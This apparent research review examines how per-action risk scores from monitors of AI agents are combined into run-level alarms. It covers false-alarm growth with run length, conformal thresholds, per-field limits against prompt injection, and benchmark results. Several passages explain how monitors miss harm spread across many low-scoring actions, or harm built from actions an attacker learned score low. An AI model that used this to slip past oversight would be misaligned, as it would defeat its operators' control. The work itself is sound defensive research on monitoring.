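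Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how often false alarms on single calls lead to a whole run being flagged. In the experiment, one agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret. Before each of the second agent's model calls, a monitor read that agent's internal activations and predicted whether the call would leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. In the test runs where the agent refused throughout, the median run had 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of runs of that length would be flagged. The monitor flagged 59% of the test runs where the agent refused, because its false alarms tended to fall in the same runs.

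With this threshold, the monitor caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one refusing run in 20 set off an alarm, and the monitor caught only 21% of the leaking calls. The first threshold could suit an operator who sends single calls for a quick review, but it would be a poor choice for stopping the agent.

### How scoring errors grow with length

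Errors in the scores also add up even when no single action triggers an alarm. Suppose every action in a harmless run should score 0, but the monitor gives each one 0.001. Over n actions, the total error is 0.001 × n under the additive rule and 1 − 0.999ⁿ under the independence rule.

Under the maximum rule, an error that shifts every score by the same amount shifts the run's score by that amount, however long the run is. Random errors do more harm in longer runs, which have more chances of an unusually high score. Suppose harmless actions score 0.10 on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.02. The last column shows how the average highest score rises as the run gets longer.

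| Actions | Sum, constant error | Independence score, constant error | Highest score, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.150 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.632 | 0.165 |

A threshold of 0.16 would flag 1.3% of the harmless ten-action runs, 13% of the hundred-action runs and 74% of the thousand-action runs.

These errors can also change which runs look most dangerous. If ordinary actions wrongly score 0.01 each, 50 of them add as much to the sum as one action that scores 0.5. Under the independence rule, about 69 of them have the same effect as that one action. A long harmless run can therefore rank above a shorter run that contains a serious warning sign, and changing the threshold doesn't correct the ranking.

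The agent's pace can also matter if the monitor's settings are in seconds instead of actions. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) tested a fixed threshold on an accumulating score while varying the time between actions. The alarm was either on constantly or never went off, and it switched from one to the other within a tenfold change in the interval. Intervals for the same agent can differ by a factor of 10 to 100 between deployments, for example because one requires human approval.

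### Correcting for length

One remedy is for the operator to measure a baseline b, the average score of harmless actions, and add up pᵢ − b instead of pᵢ. Harmless runs then have an average total of 0 at any length, but random errors still spread the totals in proportion to the square root of the length. With the errors above, about 0.1% of harmless hundred-action runs would end with a total above 0.6, compared with about 17% of harmless thousand-action runs.

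Subtracting a baseline from each score also lets low-risk actions offset a later risky one. With a baseline of 0.10, twenty actions that score 0.05 bring the total to −1, which is enough to cancel out a later action with the highest possible score. Quality engineers avoid this with CUSUM, a method that never lets the total fall below 0. The chance of a false alarm still grows as the run continues.

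Another remedy is a stricter threshold for longer runs. To flag at most 5% of harmless thousand-action runs, a monitor with independent errors can flag only about 0.005% of single actions. The length of a run isn't known in advance, but the software can impose a maximum and set the threshold for that. Or the operator can give each action a shrinking share of the 5%, such as 0.05/(t(t + 1)) for action t. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the run. But the false-alarm rate allowed for the hundredth action is only 0.0005%, so the monitor would miss most harm that comes late.

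Thresholds may also need to differ by type of task. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.67% overall but 14.29% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred. Mixed run lengths have a similar effect. If half of an operator's harmless runs have ten actions and half have 1,000, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.01% of actions will flag about 4.8% of all runs, but 9.5% of the long ones and 0.1% of the short ones.

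Averaging keeps constant errors from growing with the length of a run. *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training agents that operate computers, averages its step scores so that an agent gets no extra reward for taking more steps. In a risk monitor, however, averaging lets harmless actions dilute a harmful one. A tail mean, the average of the highest few scores in a run, is a compromise. Adding harmless actions can't lower it, but it still drifts upward with length, though less than the maximum does. Naagarajan and Streif found that averaging the top three scores detected failures significantly better than the maximum on three of 13 datasets.

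### Risk per use

The geometric mean in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, which keeps an agent's score from approaching 1 as it gains skills, is an average of a different kind:

R = 1 − (Π(1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ)^(1/N)

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that skill i, a set of written instructions for the agent, causes a violation. The weight nᵢ is the number of times the agent used that skill over some period, and N is the total for all skills.

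Suppose an agent used one skill with a risk of 0.01 ninety times and another with a risk of 0.3 ten times. Combining the two skills with the independence rule gives 0.307, while the geometric mean gives 0.044, which is best read as a typical risk per use. If the probabilities apply to each use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the 100 uses is 1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

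Risk per use helps compare agents that do different amounts of work. It can't show whether a given amount of work is safe, because an agent that doubles its use of every skill keeps the same score. Adding uses of a harmless skill lowers the score, although the expected number of violations stays the same.

The paper presents the formula as an initial heuristic. It also estimates a skill's current risk by adding up the scores of successive edits to its file, so a small constant error per edit would accumulate as the number of edits grows, before the geometric mean is applied.

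### Taking the threshold from whole runs

The operator can set the threshold from the highest score in each harmless past run, as Sadhuka and colleagues did with successful runs. A run sets off at least one alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so the operator doesn't need to model the effect of run length or the dependence between actions. This method requires only that the past runs are independent of each other and resemble future ones.

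A small sample forces a cautious choice. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of future harmless runs will set off an alarm, an operator needs at least 59 harmless runs. With 59, the threshold has to be the highest score in any of them. With 100 it can be the second highest, and with 372 the twelfth highest. In general, the minimum number of runs is

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and δ is the permitted chance that the threshold turns out too low.

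Schirmer and colleagues compare this guarantee with a weaker one, which limits the false-alarm rate only on average over all the samples the operator might draw. The weaker guarantee needs only 19 runs for a 5% limit. In their tests, it allowed a less strict threshold, which caught more failures, but with an unlucky sample the operator's false-alarm rate can exceed the limit.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance, shows a drawback of calibrating on whole histories. In simulated fleets with a 5% limit on false alarms, this calibration brought the rate down to 3.3% by widening the thresholds by 40% on average, but the paper's measure of how much an attacker could do unnoticed rose from 0.076 to 0.123.

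A correctly chosen threshold can still fail on new tasks. Gao applied the method to AgentDojo, treating ten attempts at the same task as one unit. For two monitors, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate to at most 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases evidently differed from those used to set the thresholds. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold for 5% false alarms.

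Raghav found that the threshold must also be set on past runs that the monitor wasn't trained on. A threshold set on the training runs, with a target false alarm rate of 5% of runs, flagged 29% of the refusing runs in the test.

### How ToolChain-CRC accepts or stops a run

Opoku and Banahene limit accepted failures instead of false alarms. Their method, ToolChain-CRC, uses *conformal risk control*, which chooses a threshold from past cases so that the average loss on similar new cases stays below a target.

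The method starts with n past runs in which every step has a raw score and an audited label. The independence rule combines the raw scores into a run score S and the labels into a run label Y. Y is 1 if any step failed completely and 0 if no step failed at all.

For a threshold λ, the system accepts a run if S ≤ λ. The loss is Y for an accepted run and 0 for a stopped one. ToolChain-CRC chooses the largest λ for which

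(1 + total loss on past runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 comes from assuming that the next run will be an accepted failure. With 499 past runs and a target α of 0.08, the left side is at most 0.08 if the threshold accepts no more than 39 failed runs. With fewer than 12 past runs, no threshold qualifies, even if none of the runs failed. An operator can also choose a stricter threshold after weighing the harm from failures against the harm from stopping runs.

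The independence score doesn't have to be a correct probability, because the method uses it only to rank runs. If errors raise all the scores, the threshold rises with them. But calibration doesn't correct the ranking, so if long harmless runs score higher than short harmful ones, any threshold low enough to stop the harmful runs will also stop the harmless ones.

### An alarm during the run

ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm that can go off before the run ends. At each step it subtracts the target α from the step's loss Rₛ, and updates a running product:

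Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × exp(η(Rₜ − α) − ψ)

The operator chooses η, which controls how strongly the alarm reacts, and a correction ψ that keeps the average multiplier at or below 1 while the risk is acceptable. The product of the multipliers starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below δ however long the run is.

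This alarm needs a loss for every step while the agent is working, but audited labels usually come later. An operator could use an automatic check instead, but the guarantee would apply only to what the check measures. The target also has to be suitable for a single step. A failure rate of 8% per step doesn't exceed a target of 8%, but a run of 20 independent steps at that rate has an 81% chance of at least one failure. The experiments tested the rule for accepting runs, and no false-alarm rate is reported for this alarm.

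### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, on average, at most a fraction α of all comparable runs, including those the system stops, are accepted and fail. It doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted runs or within any particular type of task. If α is 8%, a system could stop 90 of every 100 runs, accept the other ten, have eight of those fail, and still meet the guarantee.

It also requires the past and future runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. A new tool, a new model or different users can break this assumption. An attacker can also break it by learning which actions score low and building an attack from them.

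Opoku and Banahene tested the method on simulated agents and on question-answering tasks built from SQuAD, a public set of questions about short passages. Partway through each test, they made the right passage harder to retrieve or the tools less reliable. The table shows accepted failures per run after the change, with a target of 8%. "Fixed run threshold" uses the whole run's score but doesn't adjust to the change.

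| Test | Final answer only | Fixed run threshold | ToolChain-CRC | Runs stopped by ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% |
| Harder simulated tasks | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.2% |
| SQuAD retrieval | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| SQuAD agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |
| Live agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

For the two simulations, the last column includes runs from before the change. When Opoku and Banahene repeated the simulations with 20 random seeds, ToolChain-CRC averaged 1.9% and 0.5%.

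Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run instead of only the final answer. The exception was the live agent, where the fixed run threshold missed the target by a wide margin. Even a rule that used only the prompt and retrieval did better, at 14.5%.

ToolChain-CRC's live result of 5.5% is the share of all runs that it accepted and that had failed. This figure makes the method look safer than it is, because it accepted only 13.6% of runs, and about 40% of those had failed. Retrieval alone failed in 91.4% of the tasks, so at most 8.6% of runs had no failure.

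Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for how much a system must reject to limit failures among the cases it accepts. If a share μ of all cases fail, and at most a share α of accepted cases may fail, any method has to reject at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

With μ = 0.914 and α = 0.08, this is 90.7% of runs, even with perfect scores. An operator can do this calculation before building a monitor, and may conclude that improving the agent is a better use of time.

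The tests also provide little evidence about long runs. Each simulated run had three possible points of failure, and the live agent followed a short fixed routine with deterministic tools. It is unclear whether the run score would still separate good runs from bad ones after hundreds of actions.

### When new runs differ from old ones

To adjust to drift, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. It then reports the *effective sample size*, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of past run i. If 1,000 runs have equal weights, the effective sample size is 1,000. If ten of them share all the weight equally, it is 10, and the threshold is based on very little evidence.

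The method can also add a margin to its target, based on how far the new runs have moved and how quickly failure rates seem to change with distance. In one test the median margin after the change was 0.675, which raises the limit from the target of 0.08 to 0.755 and leaves almost no guarantee. The actual rate of accepted failures was 0.3%, but the system had stopped 97.7% of the runs. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a warning to stop more runs or collect new data.

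Kotte tested what happens without such a warning, using models that extracted information or answered questions. When Kotte moved a threshold to another dataset where the model's error rate was above the target, the threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't fix this at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested.

### Separate limits for recipients and credentials

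An overall limit can also hide failures in a small but dangerous part of each action. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied the fields of tool calls, such as the recipient, text and attachments of an email. A web page may reasonably influence an email's text but shouldn't determine its recipient. They count a field as violated if untrusted text changes it against the user's wishes.

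A test on InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, set an overall limit of 10% on violated fields that the system let through. The result was 2.9%, but the system had let through every attacked *target* field, the kind that decides where an action goes. The average stayed low because there were enough harmless fields.

If a fraction p of all fields have a certain role, an overall limit of α allows up to α/p of the fields in that role to be violated. On AgentDojo, about 12% of fields were target fields, so an overall limit of 1% would allow about 8% of them to be violated. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role its own limit and threshold, and choose the threshold with the same formula as in ToolChain-CRC. On InjecAgent, this reduced the number of violated target fields to zero.

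Setting a separate limit for each role requires enough data on each one. For a role with n past fields, the smallest limit the formula can support is 1/(n + 1). Credentials were so rare that this minimum averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands to reach a limit of 1%. The guarantee then covers only the pooled group as a whole, so credentials could still do worse than the group's average.

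Role-specific limits also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, from 35.1% without a defence to 25.2% if the system restored the flagged fields to trusted values, and to 9.9% if it rejected flagged calls. These are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent had no chance to try something else.

Attackers can also defeat a threshold by changing their methods. When the planted text no longer contained the attacker's value word for word, a single threshold set on the old attacks let through 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Setting new role-specific thresholds on examples of the new attack reduced this to 0.04%, but the system then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

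For long runs, an operator could set separate limits for payments, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions. That way, a thousand harmless file reads can't make up for a high failure rate in payments.

### How many clean runs are enough

An operator may also want to show that harm is rare before letting an agent work unattended. If the chance of harm per run is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the operator sees no harm in those runs, setting this expression equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence limit on p. This limit is about 3/n for small p (the rule of three).

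| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* average 94.3 minutes. At that length, the runs in the last row would take more than five years of agent time, or about 20 days with 100 agents working in parallel. If one of the runs causes harm, the operator needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same limit.

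The runs have to be independent. Three hundred runs of 100 actions contain 30,000 actions, but they are only 300 trials of whether a run causes harm. Repeating 300 tasks 100 times each doesn't give 30,000 independent trials, because an agent that handles a task safely once will often do so every time. The tasks also have to resemble real use, including any attacks.

Finally, a run can be counted as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm in it. If the audit catches half of all harmful runs, 30,000 runs with no detected harm support an upper limit of about 1 in 5,000 on the rate of harmful runs.

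## Testing which rule predicts bad outcomes

A researcher can compare aggregation rules by applying them to the same per-action scores and checking which one most reliably separates good runs from bad ones. The result depends on whether a "bad" run is one where the agent failed its task, did something harmful in a simulation, or caused real damage. Nearly all published comparisons cover failed tasks and wrong answers.

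### Four rules on the same runs

Naagarajan and Streif compared the maximum, the mean, the mean of the three highest scores and the last step's score. Their step scores measure how unusual the model's internal activations are. The agents either served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, or answered questions from GSM8K (mathematics problems) and FinQA (calculations from financial reports). The table shows each rule's AUROC on the ten of their 13 datasets for which they give figures.

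| Dataset and model | Maximum | Top three | Mean | Last step | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and shop, Llama-8B | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.710 | 165 |
| Airline and shop, Llama-8B, other simulated customer | 0.810 | 0.725 | 0.651 | 0.596 | 150 |
| Airline, Llama-70B | 0.834 | 0.851 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 50 |
| Shop, Llama-8B | 0.473 | 0.413 | 0.440 | 0.482 | 115 |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 0.645 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 100 |
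| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.718 | 1,319 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-24B | 0.631 | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 300 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-32B | 0.809 | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.656 | 300 |
| FinQA, Llama-8B | 0.726 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.758 | 191 |
| FinQA, Mistral-24B | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.690 | 191 |

The maximum was best or tied for best on only three of the 13 datasets. Naagarajan and Streif think this depends on how runs go wrong. A customer service agent usually failed at one decisive step, where it gave up, and the maximum picks out that step. A wrong answer to a calculation mildly disturbed several steps, so averaging a few high scores worked better.

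The table fits this explanation only in part. The top-three mean beat the maximum for the larger Llama model on airline tasks, and the maximum was best for Mistral on FinQA. The maximum's clearest win, 0.810 against 0.651 for the mean, comes from a dataset with only 13 successful runs, so a handful of unusual runs could change the result a lot. The shop dataset had five successful runs, and every rule did worse there than guessing.

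They didn't test the additive or independence rules. The independence rule doesn't apply to their scores, which can exceed 1. They could easily have summed the scores, but a sum equals the mean times the number of steps, so it would also depend on the run's length.

### Run length as a competitor

Run length alone is a good predictor of bad outcomes. On a larger set of 660 customer service runs, the number of steps had an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for the maximum rule. Counting steps is the same as using the additive rule with a monitor that gives every action the same score. The additive rule can therefore make a monitor look useful even if it can't distinguish risky actions from safe ones. With such a constant-score monitor, the independence rule would rank the runs in the same order as the additive rule, while the maximum and the mean would give every run the same score and an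 AUROC of 0.5.

How well run length predicted failure also varied with the task. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, and the step count reached an AUROC of 0.769, almost the same as the maximum rule's 0.783. On shop tasks, the step count reached only 0.585, against 0.794 for the maximum rule. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the maximum score that transcript length could predict, the score's AUROC over all runs fell from 0.787 to 0.679.

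Any rule should have to predict bad outcomes better than run length does, on each type of task separately. If a rule does no better than a step count, scoring the actions isn't worth the effort.

Most failures in these runs were also harmless. Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs and found that only 66 of 596 failures contained a point after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. In most of the others, the agent stopped early and passed the customer to a human, which may be the safest thing for a confused agent to do. In 82 of a smaller set of 144 failures, the agent tried to make a wrong change to the customer's records. The maximum rule detected those failures better than the failures where the agent gave up, with an AUROC of 0.902 against 0.763. This is encouraging for harm detection, but the figures cover only the maximum rule, so they don't show whether another rule would have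 done better.

### Other comparisons on failed tasks

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on four sets of tasks that require several tool calls. One of their confidence scores is the probability the model gave to the exact text of each action. They combined these scores by taking the mean, the minimum, the first or the last. Taking the minimum corresponds to the maximum rule, since the action with the lowest confidence is the riskiest.

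Changing the rule could reverse whether higher confidence predicted success or failure. On telephone support tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, the first action's confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the mean confidence across actions reached 0.73. With GPT-4o mini on the same tasks, the first action reached 0.61 and the mean only 0.38. The margins of error were often around 0.10 even where the data included at least 20 successes and 20 failures, so many smaller differences between the rules may be due to chance.

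Methods that assessed the run as a whole were usually more reliable. In one method, the model read its own transcript and estimated whether it had succeeded. In another, Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and measured how much the runs agreed. An operator could repeat runs in a test environment, but not with an agent that is sending real payments.

Research on mathematical reasoning offers the closest test of the independence rule. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares ways of combining the scores for a solution's steps, where a high score means a good step, and uses the combined score to select the best of up to 128 solutions. Multiplying the step scores corresponds to the independence rule, and taking the lowest corresponds to the maximum rule. The mean worked well, and the lowest score did almost as well. The highest score worked badly because one excellent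 step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The researchers still chose the lowest score as their standard rule because, they argued, a single mistake invalidates a proof. The same argument applies to an agent only if one action can do all the damage.

### TRACER

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine a tail mean with the maximum. They first give each step a risk based on four signs of trouble:

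- the model found its own words improbable
- the agent repeated itself
- a tool's result didn't match the agent's request
- the user's reply didn't match the agent's message

Each sign gets a weight, and the step's risk is the highest of the weighted signs. If a run has N steps, let K be a fixed fraction k of them, rounded down but never below one. The run's score is

(1 − w) × (mean of the K highest risks) + w × (highest risk)

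where w is between 0 and 1. Tayebati and colleagues choose k, w and the other weights by trying many combinations on runs with known outcomes.

With k = 0.1 and w = 0.5, a 100-step run with one step at a risk of 0.9 and the rest at 0.1 scores 0.54. A run of the same length with ten steps at 0.6 and the rest at 0.1 scores 0.60. The maximum rule would instead rank the first run as riskier.

Because K is a fraction of the number of steps, adding harmless steps can lower the score. If the agent in the second run takes another 100 steps at 0.1, K doubles to 20 and the score falls from 0.60 to about 0.48. An average of the three or ten highest scores doesn't have this weakness.

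Tayebati and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of a breakdown, under two assumptions. Each step's hazard must be at most c times its risk score, for some constant c, and the risks outside the K highest must add up to at most η. Then

Pr(breakdown) ≤ c × K × E[mean of the K highest risks] + cη

K times the mean of the K highest risks is their sum, so this is the union bound with a limit on the risks left out. The proof therefore supports adding hazards more than averaging them. With c = 0.01, η = 1 and an average tail mean of 0.3, the bound is 0.04 for a run of 100 steps and 0.31 for one of 1,000, so a fixed threshold on the TRACER score can't guarantee the same safety at both lengths. The paper doesn't estimate c or η, and no value of c works for a leak in which every step scores 0.

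The tests used three models on τ²-bench, where an agent and a simulated user solve airline, retail and telephone problems together. TRACER predicted failed tasks with an AUROC of 0.673 to 0.809, and did better than four other measures of uncertainty in all nine combinations of model and domain. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.04 to 0.20. However, run length wasn't among the alternatives, so some of TRACER's success could come from detecting that an agent is stuck in a long, repetitive run.

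TRACER also raised alarms early. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, it flagged 97.3% of failed runs within the first fifth of the run, compared with 66.2% for the best alternative. These figures cover only failed runs, so a threshold that successful runs also cross early would score just as well.

TRACER lost about 70% of its average lead over the best alternative when Tayebati and colleagues removed the signs from the user's side, and about 85% when they removed those from the agent's side. They also tried replacing the maximum with a sum, a product or separate scores. The maximum was best in all nine combinations, although its lead over the sum was sometimes only 0.004. They appear to have varied how the signs combine within a step, so the result isn't evidence for using the maximum across a whole run.

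### What safety benchmarks count as unsafe

Researchers who study harm usually work with simulated runs, and the definition of an unsafe run differs between benchmarks.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels 497 of 1,000 runs as unsafe. Each unsafe run also has labels for where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what kind of harm would follow, such as lost privacy or money. All the runs are synthetic, with requests, tool results and agent responses written by language models, and people then checked every label. The researchers made safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, where the safe version either has no risk or shows the agent handling it correctly. In some runs, a danger planted early takes effect only several turns later.

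HINTBench excludes attacks. Wang and colleagues label a run unsafe if the agent's own mistake could have serious or irreversible consequences, such as a wrong payment. They leave out ordinary bugs, but the boundary is hard to draw. In one of their risky runs, for example, an agent invents a hotel's address after the lookup fails.

Of the 596 runs in HINTBench, 536 are synthetic. The other 60 reconstruct patterns that the researchers found when auditing office agents inside a company, and they contain no original logs. To create the risky synthetic runs, the researchers took safe ones and changed one to three points in each. Three people then reviewed the candidates, and the benchmark includes only runs that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases, which a monitor would still have to judge in real use.

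*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, not a benchmark, and is unrelated to TRACER. Hong and colleagues tested the detector on existing collections of runs. One of these, ASSEBench, has strict and lenient labels because people can disagree about whether an action was safe, and Hong and colleagues used the lenient ones. Another, R-Judge, draws on real agent interactions, according to Li and colleagues. Even so, its "unsafe" labels reflect a human reader's judgement of the record, not a measured loss.

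### Whole-run judges and step-by-step monitors

Control evaluations, which test safeguards against an agent that may be working against its operator, must also score either individual actions or whole runs.

On HINTBench, models were much better at judging complete runs than partial ones. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 on complete runs, while trained people scored 91.0. When the researchers cut the unsafe runs off just after the first risky action, Sonnet scored 64.4 and no model scored above 64.5. The shortened set had a different mix of safe and unsafe cases, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. A live monitor that has to stop a risky action has even less of the record to use, because it must decide before the action happens.

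Recognising a bad run was also much easier than finding the bad step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.4 for locating risky steps to within three steps, and 45.9 when it also had to name the general type of mistake. A model that judges whole runs well may therefore not give useful scores to single actions.

Specialised safety models did poorly on HINTBench with their standard instructions. One version of AgentDoG, a model trained to judge agent runs, judged 73.3% of the synthetic runs correctly. Calling every run unsafe would have been correct for 74.6% of them.

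In TRACE, one model compresses the whole run into 16 vectors, and a second model reads the original run together with those vectors. Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE, the memory-based monitor that was also tested against ReDiR. MAGE updates its notes as the run proceeds. They sorted part of LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts, by how the evidence of danger was spread out. The table shows the percentage of unsafe cases that each method caught.

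| Evidence of danger | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| A few clear signs among much harmless text | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| An early sign that matters only later | 35.8% | 63.1% |
| Parts that are harmful only together | 33.2% | 60.6% |

MAGE did worse when it had to identify an important detail before the rest of the evidence arrived. TRACE's results hardly varied, but it missed more than a third of the unsafe cases in every row. On R-Judge, where the runs are short, TRACE was only about one percentage point more accurate than MAGE or ordinary fine-tuning when all three used Qwen3-8B.

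Hong and colleagues expected methods that aggregate step scores to fail when the steps are harmful only in combination. Their argument is sound if the scorer sees one step at a time, but they didn't test taking the maximum or the sum of the scores. In another study, He and colleagues showed how much it helps to judge steps against the whole run, but they didn't compare aggregation rules either.

Some studies of simulated attacks have varied how a system treats accumulated risk. For example, LoopHarness replaced its latch with decay, and RATION added limits one kind at a time. None of these studies compared the maximum, additive and independence rules on the same scores.

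### When bad runs are rare

Benchmarks contain far more bad runs than real use normally would, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they are. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of runs are bad, a monitor that catches a share T of them and wrongly flags a share F of the good ones has a precision of

Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector adds tool errors and unusual text to the maximum activation score. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 63.2% of failures. Its precision on the test data was 0.98 because 87% of the runs had failed. The table shows the precision the formula gives for lower failure rates.

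| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 57.6% | 0.38 | 0.10 |

In 1,000 runs with ten failures, the detector at the 10% setting would flag about six failures and 99 successful runs. A team with time to review those 105 runs could still find this useful, but stopping them all automatically would mostly interrupt successful runs.

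Whole-run judges have the same problem. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of unsafe runs, but its published precision implies it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. If 1% of runs were unsafe, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Newer models may do better, but with so few unsafe runs, even a judge that caught all of them could flag only about 1% of safe runs if half of its alarms were to be correct.

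AUROC can hide this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag most good runs. An operator who can review one run in 100 should compare how many bad runs each rule catches at that rate.

### No test against recorded damage

No one appears to have published a test of several aggregation rules against recorded damage, such as money lost or customer records exposed. Existing results for failed tasks and simulated harm may not carry over to real damage. For example, a rule that detects an agent giving up could easily miss an agent that confidently pays the wrong supplier.

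Such a test would need the score of every action in a large number of real runs, together with an audit of what the agent did in each run. Companies that operate agents could collect this data, but few would want to publish a record of their losses. If one run in 1,000 causes damage, finding 50 damaging runs requires about 50,000 runs. Even then, an AUROC near 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. Testing the rules on the same runs makes the comparison more precise, because much of the random error affects all the rules alike.

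### A test an operator can run

Until such data exist, an operator can stage harm in a test environment and compare the rules there. The operator would write three versions of each task: one in which the agent does only harmless work, one in which it causes harm in a single action, and one in which it causes the same harm through ten smaller actions. All three should use similar tools and have the same number of actions, so that run length doesn't distinguish them. The harmless version should also look as suspicious as legitimate work often does. For example, if the harm is sending customer records to a stranger, the agent in the harmless version could send them to an approved auditor.

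The operator then adds ordinary work to these runs to make a short set and a long set. In the example below, each ordinary action scores 0.01, and each run also contains one legitimate but unusual action that scores 0.10. The harmful action scores 0.50 when done in one step, or 0.06 for each part when split into ten.

| Run | Maximum | Mean of top three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 100 actions | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.09 |
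| Harm in one action, 100 actions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| Harm in ten actions, 100 actions | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Harmless, 500 actions | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5.09 |
| Harm in one action, 500 actions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.58 |
| Harm in ten actions, 500 actions | 0.10 | 0.07 | 5.59 |

The maximum can't distinguish the divided harm from harmless work. The sum ranks both harmful versions above the harmless one at each length, but a single threshold high enough to let the long harmless run finish would miss all the harm in the short runs. The mean of the top three separates harmful from harmless runs in every case here. It would fail on the divided harm if each run contained three unusual actions at 0.10 instead of one, so the test needs realistic harmless runs.

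A useful report would give the share of harmful runs that each rule catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept. It should give these results separately for each run length, and for harm divided across several actions and harm done in one. It should also compare the rules with a simple step count and with a model that judges the whole run. If every rule does badly on divided harm, the scorer probably needs more context.

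The operator should choose the rule, its settings and the threshold on one set of tasks, write them down, and then test them once on tasks that weren't used to make the choice. Otherwise a rule can come out best by luck. Suppose four rules all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.04. The best of the four would then score about 0.79 on average. If the rules are scored on the same runs, their errors are correlated, so the best score is inflated by less, but it is still inflated.

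Naagarajan and Streif followed this practice, keeping the maximum rule they had chosen before the test even though it weakened their results. On GSM8K with Mistral, the maximum rule scored 0.631, while a simple comparison of the run's text scored 0.669. Using the last step's score instead would have produced a tie.
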